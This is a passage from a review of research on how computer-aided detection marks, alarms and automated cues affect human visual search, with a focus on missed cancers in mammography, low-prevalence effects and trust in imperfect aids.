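Coverage is a poor measure partly because no fixed field of view separates what people see from what they don't. Wu and Wolfe (2022), in *The Functional Visual Field(s) in simple visual search*, recorded the eye movements of 18 people as they looked for a T among 79 Ls on a plain display. When the T was only 2 degrees (roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length) from where someone was looking, the next eye movement went to it less than half the time, and one of the next three did about 70% of the time. An area a researcher counts as covered may therefore contain a clearly visible target that the person has not noticed.

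### Stopping early or looking elsewhere

The eye data leave two explanations for the missed targets. People may have ended their search sooner because they expected the program to have marked any target. Or they may have searched for just as long but spent more of that time on the marks.

Total search time did not fall in Drew's experiments, which favours the second explanation but does not rule out the first. Checking marks takes time, and some displays had several. In a display with 20 Ls, for example, a program that marks 10% of them would make two false marks on average. If someone spent an extra second on those marks and gave up on the remaining letters a second earlier, the total time would be unchanged.

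Moher and colleagues found much stronger evidence of early stopping. Their displays never had more than one circle, so checking it took little time. When a display had a circle but no target, people in the group with usually accurate circles cleared it about 26% faster than people who saw the same images without circles. They were also about 19% faster when a display had neither a target nor a circle. Most of the speedup therefore seems to have come from a general decision to search less, because the program was usually right. A false circle shortened the search by a further quarter of a second.

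The less accurate circles had no such effect on search time, which suggests that the colour and shape of a mark alone don't make people stop early. In an earlier experiment by Moher, however, a bright distractor that was never the target made people stop sooner and miss more targets. People had no reason to look at that distractor, whereas it made sense to check a circle even when most circles were wrong. Tests of a related idea, that radiologists stop searching too soon after finding one abnormality, have also had mixed results, as Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) note in *Satisfaction of search*.

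Moher's study did not track eye movements, so it cannot show which letters people skipped when they stopped early. Drew's study did track them, but it had far fewer participants and more complicated displays. People probably both stop early and neglect unmarked areas, in proportions that depend on the task. With a single mark that is usually right, they check it and finish quickly. With many marks, they spend their time checking them and give the unmarked areas less attention.

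The two explanations imply different remedies. If people only stop too early, making them search longer could help. If the marks take up their attention, they may spend the extra time on the marks too. Drew suggested to Ridley that radiologists should turn the marks on only after searching thoroughly themselves. Zheng's group later compared this order with showing the marks from the start. But Du-Crow's result suggests that people may still do the first search less thoroughly when they know help is coming.

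## Rare cancers: how low prevalence, timing and wording change the cost

In the main letter experiments, a third or a half of the displays contained a target, whereas fewer than one woman in a hundred in British breast screening has cancer. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Marks might therefore do more harm in screening than in a laboratory test where cancers are common.

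### Why people miss rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in *Rare items often missed in visual search* (2005) that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Participants looked for a tool in grey pictures of overlapping, see-through objects. They missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did, as Kunar (2022) recounts in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*.

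Some of these misses are accidental key presses. Someone who has pressed "absent" a hundred times in a row may press it again just as the target comes into view. In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) pasted a cancer into X-rays of healthy breasts, asked 24 people with no medical training to find it, and let them correct accidental answers. When 2% of the images contained the cancer, corrections reduced misses from 18.5% to 10.2%. That was still far above the 0.7% missed after corrections when 50% of the images contained it.

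Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) explained the rest by proposing that people stop searching sooner and want more evidence before they report a target. Both changes make some sense, since a person who always answers "absent" at 1% prevalence is right 99% of the time. Eye tracking supports the first, because people never look at most of the rare targets they miss. The second fits experiments in which d-prime stayed about the same as targets became rarer. Making people slow down did not remove the effect.

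Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancers to the ordinary work of a screening service. The readers missed 30% of them, a larger share than at high prevalence. By contrast, Gur and colleagues (2003) found that prevalence barely changed the area under the ROC curve for abnormalities such as lung nodules and rib fractures. These results are compatible because the ROC area does not measure how readily a reader reports a target.

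### Boxes on mammograms

Melina Kunar, a psychologist at the University of Warwick, has led much of the work on marks and rare targets. In an early experiment, Russell and Kunar (2012) asked people to find a T among Ls. A cue surrounded three fifths of the Ts, appeared in the wrong place for one fifth, and was absent for the rest. According to Kunar and colleagues, people found more of the correctly cued Ts than when no cues were used, but missed more of the others.

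The 2017 study used the same proportions on mammograms, with a red box as the mark. At low prevalence, another 24 people each searched 5,000 images, 100 of which contained a cancer. The box surrounded the cancer in 60 of those 100 images, appeared elsewhere in 20, and was absent from 20. About a quarter of the cancer-free images also had a box. The researchers told people that the box would usually surround the cancer but could be wrong or missing.

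| | Cancers missed at 50% prevalence | Cancers missed at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Group that never saw boxes | 0.7% | 10.2% |
| Box on the cancer | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Box in the wrong place | 2.5% | 14.8% |
| No box on the image | 1.7% | 25.8% |

At 50% prevalence, people found nearly every cancer whether or not a box marked it, but at 2% they missed a quarter of the cancers that had no box. Over all 100 rare cancers, they missed 11.5%, slightly more than the group that never saw boxes, so the boxes brought no net gain.

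Only the loss on cancers without a box is statistically reliable. The other two differences from the group without boxes, 4.6 points each, could be due to chance. The people with boxes had searched five times as many low-prevalence images, so boredom may explain part of the loss.

A missing box may have done more harm than a wrong one because cancers were rarer in images without a box. Only about one in 190 of those images contained a cancer, whereas one in 60 of the images with a box that did not surround a cancer had one elsewhere. At 50% prevalence, a fifth of the images without a box still contained a cancer, so they were worth searching. If this explanation is right, a better program's misses would be harder to catch, because cancers would be even rarer among the images it leaves unmarked.

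AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* reports a similar pattern in an experiment where 30 students searched for letters. Missing marks did more harm when 10% of the images contained a T than when 50% did.

### When the target could be one of several masses

The results changed when people had to look for any of eight masses, four cancerous and four benign. At low prevalence, people without boxes missed 20% of the cancers. A group with boxes missed 3% of the cancers inside a box, 24% when the box was in the wrong place, and 16% when there was no box, so they did no worse than the first group on cancers without a box. Overall, they missed about 10%.

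The boxes also led to many more false alarms. People with boxes reported a mass in about 36% of the clear images, compared with 13% for those without. D-prime for cancers, calculated from these averages, fell from about 2.0 to about 1.6. The boxes seem to have made people more willing to report a mass on any image, so they caught more cancers without getting better at recognising them.

Kunar and colleagues treat this as further evidence of over-reliance, because people missed far more cancers outside the boxes than inside them. At low prevalence, though, only the wrongly placed boxes raised the miss rate above that of unaided search, and only by about four percentage points.

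A wrong box also affected how people judged the masses they had reported. They called 60% of the cancers malignant when the box was elsewhere, compared with 74% when there was no box. When another 24 people did the task at high prevalence only, the gap was smaller (72% compared with 81%). People may have assumed that anything the software had not marked was harmless.

### Showing the marks after a first look

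If a box draws people away from the rest of the image, one remedy is to hide it until they have searched. Kunar tested this with 20 untrained people and 1,000 mammograms, a tenth of them with cancer. The boxes were right, wrong or missing in the same proportions as before. In one session, people saw the boxes from the start. In the other, they gave an answer, saw the image again with its box, if it had one, and then answered a second time.

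Misses averaged 29% with boxes shown from the start and 21% with boxes shown afterwards, and false alarms did not differ significantly. These averages appear to give equal weight to cancers with a correct box, a wrong box and no box. If so, misses among the actual 100 cancers fell only from about 20 to 17.

The improvement came from cancers with a box in the wrong place. People did not find significantly more of the cancers without a box, and they missed more of the correctly boxed cancers when the box came late (11% against 6%). Like Zheng's radiologists, they may have been reluctant to change an answer they had given.

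The second answer took about half a second, on top of 1.25 seconds for the first, which left little time for new searching. Kunar suggests that a late box in the wrong place made people think they had missed something, so they switched to "present". The scoring would count that as finding the cancer even if they had never seen it. But such switching should also have raised false alarms on cancer-free images with a box, and false alarms did not rise. People may instead have found these cancers during the first look, before a box could distract them. That doesn't fully explain the result either, because a first look without boxes should also have helped with the cancers that never got a box.

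### The safety-net worry

A first look without marks might help less than expected if people search carelessly because they know the marks are coming. In the safety-net experiment by Du-Crow and colleagues, people who expected marks covered less of the image but did not find significantly fewer unmarked targets. Once the marks appeared, they found many more of the marked targets than they did unaided.

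The experiment could still have failed to detect a small loss. Kunar argues that the good results with late boxes count against the worry, but the experiment compared late boxes with boxes shown from the start. Only a comparison with unaided search could show whether the first look was as careful as it would have been without CAD.

A careless first look would also distort measurements of CAD's benefit. If a trial treats the reader's answer before the marks appear as the unaided result, and expecting marks has already made that answer worse, the trial will overstate how much the marks help. A fair test needs a separate session in which readers know that no marks will appear.

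### Marks on request

Another option is to let people decide whether to see the marks. Kunar tried this with 19 people. They asked for the boxes on only 34% of images, and hardly more often when the image contained a cancer. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the boxes appeared automatically, but their false alarms fell from 30% to 17%. Detection of cancers without a box did not improve significantly.

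In *Suspicious minds* (Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman, 2020), just over 40 untrained people could click on a suspicious place to learn whether the software had marked it. Although the software had marked 90% of the microcalcification clusters, people found 66% with this help and 67% without it. The number of false alarms and the area people covered did not change significantly. A typical participant clicked on only 15 of the 36 marked clusters. Showing marks only on request avoids distracting people from the rest of the image, but it cannot reveal a target that nobody has noticed.

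### Warning people about the software

Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, left the boxes on the screen and changed the instructions. In their first experiment, half the images contained a mass. Twenty people read that the boxes greatly help people find cancers, and another 20 read that the boxes were "likely to cause you to miss a cancer" if used incorrectly. The two groups had similar numbers of misses and false alarms.

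The second experiment used stronger wording with 40 new people. One group was told that the boxes were accurate and that they should use them. The other was told that the boxes were often wrong, that people who relied on them failed to search properly, and "Please IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them". The warned group missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place and made fewer false alarms on cancer-free images with a box. They found correctly boxed cancers about as often as the other group, so they had not managed to ignore the boxes completely. They also took no longer, averaging 1.6 seconds per image against the other group's 1.7.

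When only 10% of the images contained a cancer, the strong warning still reduced false alarms but no longer reduced misses. It did not help people find cancers without a box in either experiment. An order to ignore boxes is little help when there is no box, and a warning may be too weak to overcome the habit of stopping early when cancers are rare.

Even the successes are uncertain. The statistical evidence for fewer misses at 50% prevalence was weak. The comparison group had been told to use the boxes, so some of the difference may come from that encouragement making the group perform worse. A third group with neutral instructions would have shown the effect of the warning alone.

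### Replacing the box with a message

Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, replaced the box with a short message beside the mammogram. The message could not cover tissue or draw the eyes to a particular spot. If boxes do harm only by capturing attention, the harm should have disappeared.

Four groups, totaling 152 people, each searched 300 images, 30 of which contained a cancer. The simulated software flagged 20 of the cancers and 90 of the clear images. Two groups saw a message only on flagged images, which read "Cancer Present" for one group and "Cancer Likely" for the other. The other two groups also saw a message on unflagged images, which read "Cancer Absent" for one group and "Cancer Not Likely" for the other.

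Over-reliance persisted across the four groups, with people missing more of the unflagged cancers than of the flagged ones and making more false alarms on flagged images. The gap in misses was larger when every image carried a message, and those groups also missed more cancers overall. Saying nothing about an unflagged image thus seems safer than declaring it clear, because people then found more of the unflagged cancers with no significant rise in false alarms.

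The group that saw "Cancer Present" on flagged images, and nothing on the rest, missed the fewest cancers, even though only 20 of the 110 flagged images contained a cancer. The group that saw "Cancer Likely" on flagged images missed more flagged cancers than unflagged ones, which Patterson and Kunar could not explain. Different people saw each version, so the ranking of the wordings should be replicated before anyone relies on it. No group searched without messages, so the experiment also cannot show whether even the best version beat unaided search.

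The effect persisted, which shows that what people infer from the software matters, not only where a box draws their eyes. *Sensitive to a T*, a Macquarie University thesis, also concludes that both matter, but attributes one kind of error to attention. When a mark surrounded an L and the T was elsewhere, people missed more Ts than they did without marks, but made fewer false alarms. If they had trusted the mark, they should have made more false alarms, so the mark seems to have taken up their attention instead.

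### From students to radiologists

Most of these experiments used university students who had just learned to recognise between one and eight masses. The students judged one image at a time, often in about a second, without the earlier mammograms that a radiologist can consult. Some had little reason to try hard. In the experiment with boxes on request, Kunar discarded 14% of the answers for being too fast or too slow, and urged the next group to take its time.

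How people respond also affects how many targets they miss. Kunar's participants pressed a key for "present" or "absent", whereas radiologists point to the suspicious place. *Sensitive to a T* compared the two methods and found more misses with the keys, which suggests that people search less thoroughly when they don't have to locate the target.

Other differences could mean that the laboratory results understate the problem. The lowest prevalence in Kunar's experiments was 2%, more than double the rate in British screening. If rarity leads people to neglect unmarked images, radiologists could neglect them more than Kunar's participants did.

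Radiologists also show the basic pattern, since professional readers in the studies by Zheng, Alberdi and Taplin did worse on cancers that the software had left unmarked. The size of the loss is harder to generalize to radiologists because the evidence on experience is mixed. Kunar and Watson cite evidence that experienced readers depend less on marks, but in the British trial the best readers may have lost the most on difficult cancers.

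The remedies may not carry over either. Untrained people gained nothing from marks on request in *Suspicious minds*, but Du-Crow and colleagues cite a study in which similar marks raised radiologists' area under the ROC curve from 0.83 to 0.86 without more recalls. Advance hints from people have been less useful. Dutch radiologists who heard from radiographers about suspicious areas before they started reading did not find significantly more cancers than colleagues who heard nothing, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Do warning signals boost breast radiologists' performance?*

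## Alarms and target cues: how false alarms and misses shape trust

The ideas of over-reliance and distrust come from research on alarms and automatic controls in aircraft, ships and factories. Like a hard highlight, an alarm is either on or off, depending on a threshold its designers choose.

### Misuse, disuse and two ways of responding

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley distinguished between the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use means choosing to turn it on or off. Misuse means over-relying on it, so that people stop monitoring it properly or let it bias their decisions. Distrust leads to disuse, which means neglecting automation or using it too little. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a job without considering the people who will do what remains of it.

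Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give an example of each of the two main failures, over-reliance and distrust. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not notice that an automated navigation system had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers offered.

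Parasuraman and Riley named false alarms as a common cause of disuse. These false alarms often arise because designers set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose an alarm detects 99% of fires and sounds on 1% of days without one. If there is a fire on one day in 1,000, only about one alarm in 11 is real. People who correctly learn that most of the alarms are false may then ignore a real one.

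The psychologist Joachim Meyer argued that false alarms should reduce compliance (acting when the system signals), because they make a signal less informative. Misses should instead reduce reliance (holding back when the system is silent), because they make silence less informative. A user who responded only to the relevant error would not rely less on the system because of false alarms, or comply less because of misses.

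If each mark from the invented mammography software falls on a different woman, lowering the threshold from 40 to 10 reduces the chance that a mark is right from 1 in 14 to 1 in 80. The chance that an unmarked woman has cancer also falls, from 1 in 229 to 1 in 280. A radiologist should therefore take each mark less seriously but has slightly more reason to trust an unmarked mammogram. If the extra false marks instead make the radiologist distrust the whole program, the radiologist will rely less on both the marks and their absence.

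### An experiment with two bad aids

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006, published as a journal article in 2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested whether people keep the two behaviours separate. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while they watched a gauge. The gauge's safe range changed every 30 seconds, and the students pressed a key when they noticed that the gauge had left it, which happened in half of the trials.

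One group of students had no aid. The other groups heard a spoken alert from an aid that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. Each imperfect aid was wrong in 32 of 80 trials, making it 60% reliable, and made only one kind of error. The researchers told the students which kind to expect.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
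| False alarms | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Failures missed by the aid | – | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Students' d-prime for failures | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time when the aid correctly sounded | 0.91 seconds (matching trials) | 0.41 seconds | 1.69 seconds | 0.37 seconds |
| Correct alerts accepted | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |

The miss-prone aid affected the students much as Meyer's argument predicts. They watched the gauge when the aid was silent and caught 95% of the failures it missed. This took attention away from the joystick, and they tracked worse than students with the perfect aid. But when an alert sounded, they responded just as quickly as those students.

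Students using the false-alarm-prone aid took almost twice as long to respond to correct alerts as students without an aid. They still accepted 93% of those alerts, which suggests that they checked the gauge before agreeing. The "cry wolf" effect therefore appeared mainly as delay. The students also wrongly accepted about a third of the false alarms.

False alarms seem to have reduced reliance too. This aid never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. But their tracking was poor even before any alert, with an average error of 243, compared with 182 for the miss-prone group and roughly 100 to 130 for the other two groups. The difference between the false-alarm and miss-prone groups could be due to chance, but the false-alarm group clearly did worse than the group with the perfect aid. Dixon and colleagues describe a similar result from an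 earlier eye-tracking study, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), in which frequent false alarms made people look more at the instruments the alarm was monitoring and less at their other tasks.

Dixon and colleagues offer three possible reasons why false alarms damaged both behaviours. Frequent sounds may have disrupted the joystick task. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, so they may have made the students think the aid was bad in general. Finally, the students may have watched the gauge in advance so they could judge the next alert more quickly.

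The third reason is that students may have glanced at the gauge to prepare for the next alert, even if they trusted the aid's silence. The aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, and 44% of its alerts were false, so students could expect to have to judge an alert within seconds. However, students in this group took longest to respond once the alert came, so looking ahead did not save them much time. They may have looked before the alert and then checked again after it.

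Each group had only seven or eight students after the researchers excluded one, and the aids were unusually simple. CAD produces both misses and false alarms, and its users usually don't know the exact proportion of each. *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, by Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018), cites other experiments in which misses and false alarms were similarly harmful, and some in which people trusted an aid prone to false alarms more.

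Zheng's radiologists found fewer of the cancers in unmarked tissue when CAD made more false marks. If false marks reduce reliance on CAD, the radiologists should have searched that tissue more carefully and found more. In Dixon's experiment, participants did the extra checking at the expense of the joystick task. In an image, each false mark takes up time that the reader could have spent on unmarked tissue, so a reader can be sceptical of the software and still search that tissue badly.

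### Seeing mistakes and hearing the reason for them

People can also come to distrust a reliable aid. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) ran three studies in which students judged whether slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an American army base, contained a camouflaged soldier. They had help from an automated aid that gave its own answer. The students considered the aid trustworthy at first, but after they saw it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids.

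Explaining to students why the aid might make mistakes prevented much of this distrust and led them to rely on the aid more. But the explanation also increased trust when the aid did not deserve it. It made errors easier to forgive but did not help students tell a good aid from a bad one.

An explanation of CAD errors could have the same problem. For example, telling radiologists that calcified blood vessels often trigger marks would help them reject those marks. But it might also make them feel they understand the software well enough to trust it when it leaves an area unmarked, even though the explanation doesn't cover which cancers the software misses.

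False marks are also much easier to notice than misses. A radiologist can judge most marks immediately, whereas an unmarked cancer may not be discovered for months or years. Experience with CAD could therefore lead a radiologist to distrust its marks but still over-rely on it to rule out cancer in unmarked areas.

Self-reported trust is an imperfect guide to either behaviour. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance without fully determining it. Workload also matters, because people with too much to do may depend on an aid they dislike. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, found that self-reported trust alone did not predict how much people used automation. A survey in which radiologists say they distrust CAD therefore can't establish that they search as if it were absent.

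### A cued tank and an uncued nuclear device

Military researchers have studied marks that point to real objects in a landscape. A correct mark on one target could lead a soldier to miss another that matters more.

In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) tested eight army personnel and eight civilians. They sat in a room with hilly terrain projected on its walls, wore glasses that simulated a helmet display, and looked for tanks, soldiers and land mines. An arrow pointed towards every tank and half of the mines, but none of the soldiers. It changed into a frame once the target was in view.

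In two of every 20 trials, the terrain also contained a nuclear device, which had no cue. The researchers told participants that reporting it took priority over everything else. The device contrasted more with the background than the other targets did, and it always appeared within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier.

The cues helped people find the expected targets, but people were more likely to miss the nuclear device when it was near a cued tank than when it was near an uncued soldier. Yeh and colleagues attribute this to cognitive tunnelling, in which attention narrows to the cued place. The increase in misses was smaller when the symbols moved with the landscape, so that the frame surrounded the actual target, than when they stayed fixed on the display.

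Early stopping could also explain much of the result. Participants could report only one object per trial, and the display went dark once they did. Because cues led them to tanks quickly, they had less time to come across the device. The device took priority, so they should still have looked for it before reporting a tank, but it was absent from nine trials in ten. Some of the difference could also come from how easy each object was to find, since every cued target near a device was a tank and every uncued one was a soldier.

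Radiologists can go on searching after they have examined a mark, so the experiment probably exaggerates the risk for them. But it does extend the letter experiments, in which the marked and unmarked targets were equally important. Marks still made people more likely to miss an unmarked target, even when it stood out and they had been told it mattered most.

More recent evidence that cues make people miss unmarked targets is weaker. In *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, Warden (2024) ran three experiments, using a wide desktop display, an augmented-reality headset and virtual reality. Participants searched for a routine target, with or without a cue, and for a less expected, higher-priority target that was never cued. Cues made the search more efficient, but Warden found only a trend towards missing the priority target when cues were present. Participants did tend to follow incorrect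 cues.

### Following a headset to the wrong object

A headset can place an arrow directly over the scene, so the wearer does not have to look away to use it. *Head Up versus Head Down* (Yeh, Merlo and colleagues, 2003) compared cues on a helmet display with cues on a handheld one. Later work by Warden's group reports that, with the cues 85% reliable, the helmet cue helped soldiers more than the handheld cue when it was right and did more harm when it pointed to something that was not a target.

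Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, found a similar trade-off with students. They built 48 objects from toy bricks and placed them around a room. Each participant studied a picture of one object for five seconds and then tried to find it. Without help, people chose correctly about 65% of the time. In other trials, a headset showed an arrow pointing to the object, a small map with its position highlighted, or a picture of it that stayed in view.

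For half of the 56 participants, the cues were wrong in 17% of trials. In those trials, the target was missing from the room, and the arrow or map led to a similar-looking object. Participants were supposed to select a blue block that meant "not present". The researchers had warned them that the cues might not be perfectly reliable.

| | Cue correct | Cue wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89% | 13% |
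| Picture of the target | 80% | 43% |

The map and the arrow produced almost the same results when they were wrong, and people nearly always chose the lookalike. They took longer over wrong cues, though, so they may have noticed a problem before choosing the lookalike anyway.

Some of these errors have little to do with trust. The arrow led people to an object they had to compare with a picture from memory, while the picture cue still showed them the real target, so they could check more easily. The 65% baseline also averages all unaided trials, and rejecting a lookalike is probably harder than finding an object that is there. Warden and colleagues attribute most of the errors with the arrow to automation bias, but the design can't separate that from poor memory.

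The arrow still helped overall. With ten correct cues and two wrong ones, accuracy averaged 76%, 11 points above unaided search. If the arrow had been wrong half the time and people had followed it just as readily, accuracy would have fallen to 51%.

### The 70% estimate

The headset result raises the question of how often an aid can be wrong before people would do better without it. Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon's 2007 review, *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, combined results from about 20 studies of aids that alert people or diagnose a problem. They fitted a line relating each aid's reliability to how much it had helped or harmed performance. The line crossed from benefit to harm as reliability fell below about 70%. Reliability made more difference when people had a heavy workload, probably because they then depended on even a poor aid.

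The figure is a useful summary of those studies but a poor limit for any particular aid. Reliability usually means the share of cases the aid gets right, which counts a miss and a false alarm equally. Dixon's two imperfect aids were both 60% reliable, but students did significantly worse with the false-alarm-prone one than with no aid. The harm from the miss-prone one was smaller and could have been due to chance.

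Rare targets make the reliability figure even harder to apply. In the invented mammography example, software that never marked anything would be correct for 99% of women but would miss all ten cancers. If each mark falls on a different woman, the software is correct for 97% of women at a threshold of 60, although it misses six of the ten cancers. At a threshold of 10 it marks nine of the ten but is correct for only 29% of women.

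The experiment by Moher and colleagues provides a counterexample. Their more accurate circles were right on 58% of displays and their less accurate ones on 42%, counting a display as right if the circle surrounded the T or if there was neither a T nor a circle. Both figures are well below 70%, yet people found more targets with the more accurate circles than with no circles, and no fewer with the less accurate ones. This comparison leaves out false alarms, but it does not suggest that an aid below 70% must be worse than none.

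Monfort and colleagues looked for the threshold directly. They analysed results from 140 people, some students and some recruited online, who clicked on tanks in pictures of grassland. An automated system marked possible targets with a tank symbol. For one group it sometimes failed to mark a tank, and for the other it sometimes marked a house. Its reliability varied from 25% to 100%.

When the system left some tanks unmarked, people did no worse than they had without marks, even at 25% reliability. False marks on houses did make them perform worse, even when there were fairly few. People with these marks missed more tanks and clicked on more houses, especially when the objects were far away. Every tank had a mark in this condition, so they were overlooking or dismissing correct marks. The two groups gave the systems similar trust ratings, which suggests that people did not notice how much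 the false marks harmed their performance.

The comparison has a serious weakness, though, because replacing tanks with marked houses also made tanks rarer. Each set of nine pictures contained 36 tanks and marked houses combined. At 25% reliability, the group with missing marks saw 36 tanks, while the group with false marks saw nine tanks and 27 marked houses. The low-prevalence effect could therefore explain some of the extra misses. Participants also always did the condition without marks first, so practice could have hidden some of the harm from the later systems.

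Monfort and colleagues conclude that no single minimum reliability exists, because the minimum depends on the type of error, the distance of the target and the measure of performance. Their design may exaggerate the difference between the two types of error, but the conclusion also follows from Dixon's and Moher's results. To find out whether CAD helps, a developer has to compare readers of the same kind with and without it, at the intended threshold.

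### Professional screeners and explosives alarms

Most of these participants were students, whereas airport security officers search X-ray images of bags for rare threats as their job. Some airports give them software that marks possible explosives. Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues tested such software in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (2018), with working screeners from two international airports.

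The researchers compared screening without the software with two ways of using it. In one, the software marked a suspicious area and the screener decided whether the alarm was justified. In the other, any alarm sent the bag for further inspection, whatever the screener thought.

Experienced screeners were already good at finding complete homemade bombs. For them, the software improved only the detection of bare explosives, which lack the wires and detonator that make a bomb easier to recognise. Screeners with less than a year in the job became substantially better at detecting both. The software's benefit therefore depended on what screeners could already find without it, which a single reliability figure does not capture.

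Screeners and software together detected more explosives when the alarm was final than when the screener could overrule it. There were slightly more false alarms, but the researchers considered the rate acceptable for an airport. Detection was most likely lower when screeners could overrule the alarm because they cleared some bags in which the software had correctly marked an explosive, much as radiologists dismiss some correct CAD marks along with the many false ones.

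A screener can overrule a correct alarm without distrusting the software. A block of explosive can look like food or another harmless item, so a screener might take the alarm seriously, examine the marked area carefully and still decide wrongly. Distrust would be a better explanation if the same screeners cleared more of the correctly marked bags after working with software that gave more false alarms. The gain from making alarms final also depends on a second inspection that can identify false alarms at a reasonable cost.

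### Does ignoring an aid take effort?

Kneusel and Mozer suggest that people who distrust marks spend effort ignoring them. If so, bad marks would harm even someone who had decided not to use them. Research on alarms supports the related claim that false alarms can make people slower and less accurate, but it does not establish that ignoring them takes effort.

Parasuraman and Riley define disuse as neglect, which could take no effort. The students in Dzindolet's study lost trust in an aid after seeing its mistakes, but this shows only that they gave its answers less weight. Neither the definition nor the finding is based on a measure of the effort needed to disregard an aid.

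Dixon's experiment comes closer because the false-alarm-prone aid did take up the students' time and attention. But they accepted nearly all of its correct alerts and seem to have checked the gauge first, so their effort went into verifying each alert rather than trying to ignore it.

Monfort's results suggest the opposite. As false marks became more common, people spent less time on each picture, and reported less mental fatigue than people whose system missed tanks. Monfort and colleagues think the false marks made people give up. Having fewer tanks to click on could also have saved time and effort, so the results are weak evidence that people disengaged, but they don't suggest that ignoring marks was hard work.

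Evidence from image search fits the simpler explanation that marks attract attention whether or not people trust them. Krupinski's uninformative circles made residents miss nearby tumours, and Kunar and Watson's participants could not fully ignore boxes even when told to, although trying to ignore them took no extra time. But response time is only a rough measure of effort, because people can work harder without slowing down.

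A direct test would give two groups the same images, with marks known to be random for one group and no marks for the other. If the group with marks found fewer targets, the marks would be impairing search even though people didn't trust them. To show that effort was responsible, the researchers would also need to measure it, for example by adding a second task and checking whether performance on it also fell.

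## Marks in everyday mammography: clinical results from film CAD to current AI

Patients are worse off if radiologists who use marks find fewer cancers, or recall more healthy women, than radiologists who don't. Researchers have looked for both effects in the records of more than a million American mammograms and, more recently, in clinics that use current AI. Most of these studies count all the cancers radiologists found, without separating marked from unmarked ones, so they measure only the net effect of marks.

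### How CAD became routine

The FDA approved CAD for mammography in 1998, but by 2001 radiologists were using it on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, increased its payment for CAD. By 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015).

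California Healthline's *Study: Mammograms Read by Computers Less Effective* put the price of a CAD system at $50,000 to $175,000 in 2007, and Medicare's extra payment at about $20 per mammogram. At that rate, a clinic would recover the price after 2,500 to 8,750 Medicare mammograms, ignoring running costs. The timing suggests the extra payment helped CAD spread, although the move from film to digital images also made CAD easier to use.

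CAD remained widely used despite unfavourable research. Radiology Business reports that 91.4% of digital mammography facilities used it in 2008 and 92.3% in 2016, although the researchers behind the count had expected a fall.

### Why radiologists dismiss most marks

Yeager reports in *In CAD We Trust?* that Robert Nishikawa, a CAD researcher at the University of Chicago, described a program that averaged 0.5 false marks per image, or two per four-image mammogram. Nishikawa said that about four in 1,000 screened women have cancer and that a radiologist might miss one of the four. In *Screening mammograms* (2006), a study of 21,349 mammograms, CAD marked 76% of the cancers.

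| Among 1,000 screened women | Number |
|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 4 |
| Cancers the program marks | 3 |
| Cancers a radiologist would miss alone | 1 |
| False marks | 2,000 |

If we count one mark per cancer, about one mark in 670 is on a cancer. The radiologist would have found most of those cancers anyway, so at best one mark in 2,000 reveals a cancer the radiologist would have missed. Lehman and colleagues similarly estimate that even if CAD raised sensitivity by 20%, which they call the most optimistic view, it would produce 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each extra cancer found.

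A radiologist who reads 2,000 mammograms a year would see about 4,000 false marks and at most two that reveal a cancer they had missed. The radiologist soon learns that dismissing a mark is nearly always right, and may not discover a wrong dismissal for a year or more, if ever. Nishikawa suggested that clinics review the cancers their radiologists had missed, and was almost certain they would find that the software had marked some of them.

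A high dismissal rate therefore doesn't prove that radiologists distrust CAD. In Freer and Ulissey's study, radiologists rejected 97.4% of marks. With the numbers in the table, a perfect reader would reject more than 99.8%. A reader who rejected 97.4% would still accept about 52 marks, at most three of them on cancers.

Nishikawa also described distrust that arises from what CAD leaves unmarked, rather than from false marks. Developers train CAD to find cancer, so a good program leaves many odd-looking but harmless places unmarked. Radiologists who notice those places may conclude that the program misses cancers. Marking these places too would produce even more false marks.

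Radiologists could dismiss marks after examining them or ignore them altogether. Schwartz, Hillis and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation time for screening mammography*, expected radiologists to ignore marks when there were many. They timed ten radiologists reading 1,832 mammograms during ordinary weekend work. The typical mammogram had two marks, and 22% had none. Each additional mark was associated with a 4.35% increase in reading time, or about five seconds on a two-minute reading.

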